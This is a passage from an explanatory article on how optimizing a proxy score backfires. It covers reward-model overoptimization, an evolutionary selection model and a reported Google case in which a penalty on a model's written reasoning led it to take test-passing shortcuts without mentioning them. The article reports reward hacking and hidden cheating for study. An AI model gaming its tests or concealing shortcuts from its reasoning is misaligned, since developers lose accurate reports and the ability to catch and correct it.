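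This market meets the first two conditions for selection-driven collapse, since prompts pass on their changes and spread by doing better than their rivals. But the agents don't damage anything that other agents need. Selection in the second market made them better at staying in business, which would have hurt customers who wanted correct answers. The average agent in the last round still lost about 60 units a round, but the population couldn't shrink, because a new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt.

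A closer test of evolutionary suicide would combine this market with GovSim's lake. The agents that caught the most fish would leave the most copies of their prompts, and the number of agents would fall when fish ran short. Some groups would pass on their prompts with changes, while others would keep their original prompts. If only the groups with changing prompts emptied the lake, selection would be the cause.

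### When a better score means a worse result

Developers can't directly measure everything they want from a model, so they train it on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. A common proxy is the score from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. At first, the score and the quality of the answers rise together, because the easiest way to score higher is to answer better. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting the scorer's flaws may raise the score more than improving the answers would.

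A simple example with invented numbers shows the turn. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 9 and that the scorer usually rates them correctly. But one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a trick that earns a score of 10, although the answer is worthless. A program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
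|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The program mostly finds good answers when it searches 30, and almost always finds a trick when it searches 10,000. The scorer is equally accurate in every row, but a larger search is more likely to turn up one of the scorer's rare mistakes.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large scoring model as the true judge and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then optimized for the smaller scorers' ratings in two ways: picking the highest-scoring of many answers, as in the table, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Under both methods, the small scorer's rating kept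 climbing, while the true judge's rating rose, levelled off and then fell.

For picking the best of many answers, the change in the true rating closely followed the formula

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from those the model would normally give. The constant *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how quickly the scorer's flaws take over. The true rating peaks when *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger scorers trained on more examples held up better. Since the "true" judge was itself a model, the experiment shows the shape of the curve but not where human ratings would have peaked.

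Social scientists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports a version of it in a model of evolution. In the model, each animal's performance depends on an inherited quality and on luck. Of *N* young animals, only the *N*^*γ* best performers breed, so a smaller *γ* means stronger selection. With 100,000 young, a *γ* of 0.5 leaves about 316 parents and a *γ* of 0.1 leaves about three.

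Improvement is fastest at an intermediate strength of selection, which depends on how large a part luck plays. When selection is so strong that very few animals breed, those few are mostly the luckiest, and many animals with better genes leave no young.

Selecting too hard on an imperfect measure slows improvement in the evolutionary model, whereas optimizing too hard on one made answers worse in the OpenAI experiment. The likely reason is that luck isn't inherited, so selection can't build on it from one generation to the next. But a trick that earns an undeserved high score works every time a model uses it, and training can make it more common. The evolutionary model also keeps the population at a fixed size, so it can't show whether misdirected selection would ever cause an extinction.

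### A penalty that hid the cheating

In October 2026, Google described an accident in which training made a model's cheating harder to see. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and developers read these thoughts to check for cheating, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for such cheating was accidentally applied to the written thoughts as well.

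Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheating would have seemed to fall by more than half to anyone who measured it by searching the reasoning for those words. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them in the solutions did, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

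Google compared this with a similar run in which the scorer couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Both findings come from small training runs, and Google says the run with the penalty wasn't part of the training of any model it released. Dragan and Popa gave the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

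Training made high-scoring behavior more common, and a shortcut scored better when the reasoning didn't mention it. This could produce the result without any intent to deceive.

### Selection among copies and training of one model

Google's case and the simulated market both favoured behaviour that nobody had asked for, but they worked differently. In the market, many agents competed, their prompts varied at random, and unsuccessful agents disappeared. The underlying language model never changed. *Gradient training* usually involves one model and no competitors. The model produces answers, the scorer rates them, and the developers' software calculates how to change each of the model's numerical settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. The software then adjusts all the settings slightly and repeats the process.

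Picking the best of many answers is a form of selection, but nothing inherits the result, because the model stays the same from one question to the next. Gao and colleagues found the rise and fall with this method as well as with training, so overshooting a proxy doesn't depend on which of these two methods is used.

The mathematics of training can also be similar to that of natural selection. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers use a trick and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5. The trick appears in about 37% of answers after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. A cheater in a bacterial culture would spread in the same way if it left 1.5 times as many offspring as its rivals each generation. In this sense, a model's possible answers are like a population, even though there is only one model.

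Real training resembles evolution less closely, because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters. A change that makes one answer more likely can alter the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. Breeders face a similar problem with genes that have several effects. But mutations arise at random and must then spread, while gradient training calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the result and adjusts them all at once.

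In the body-size model, larger animals did better only while smaller ones surrounded them. With a fixed scorer, a trick earns the same score whether it is rare or common, so gradient training is more like the optimizing selection described earlier. Optimizing selection could still destroy a population because the animals had to live in the environment they had made worse. But a model's training continues even if its answers become worthless, because the scorer keeps rewarding them.

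A model can't go extinct by exploiting its scorer. But its developers may get less warning than the manager of an animal population, because their main measure of success keeps improving as the answers get worse. To see the decline, they need a second measure that training doesn't optimize, such as ratings from people who check the answers carefully.
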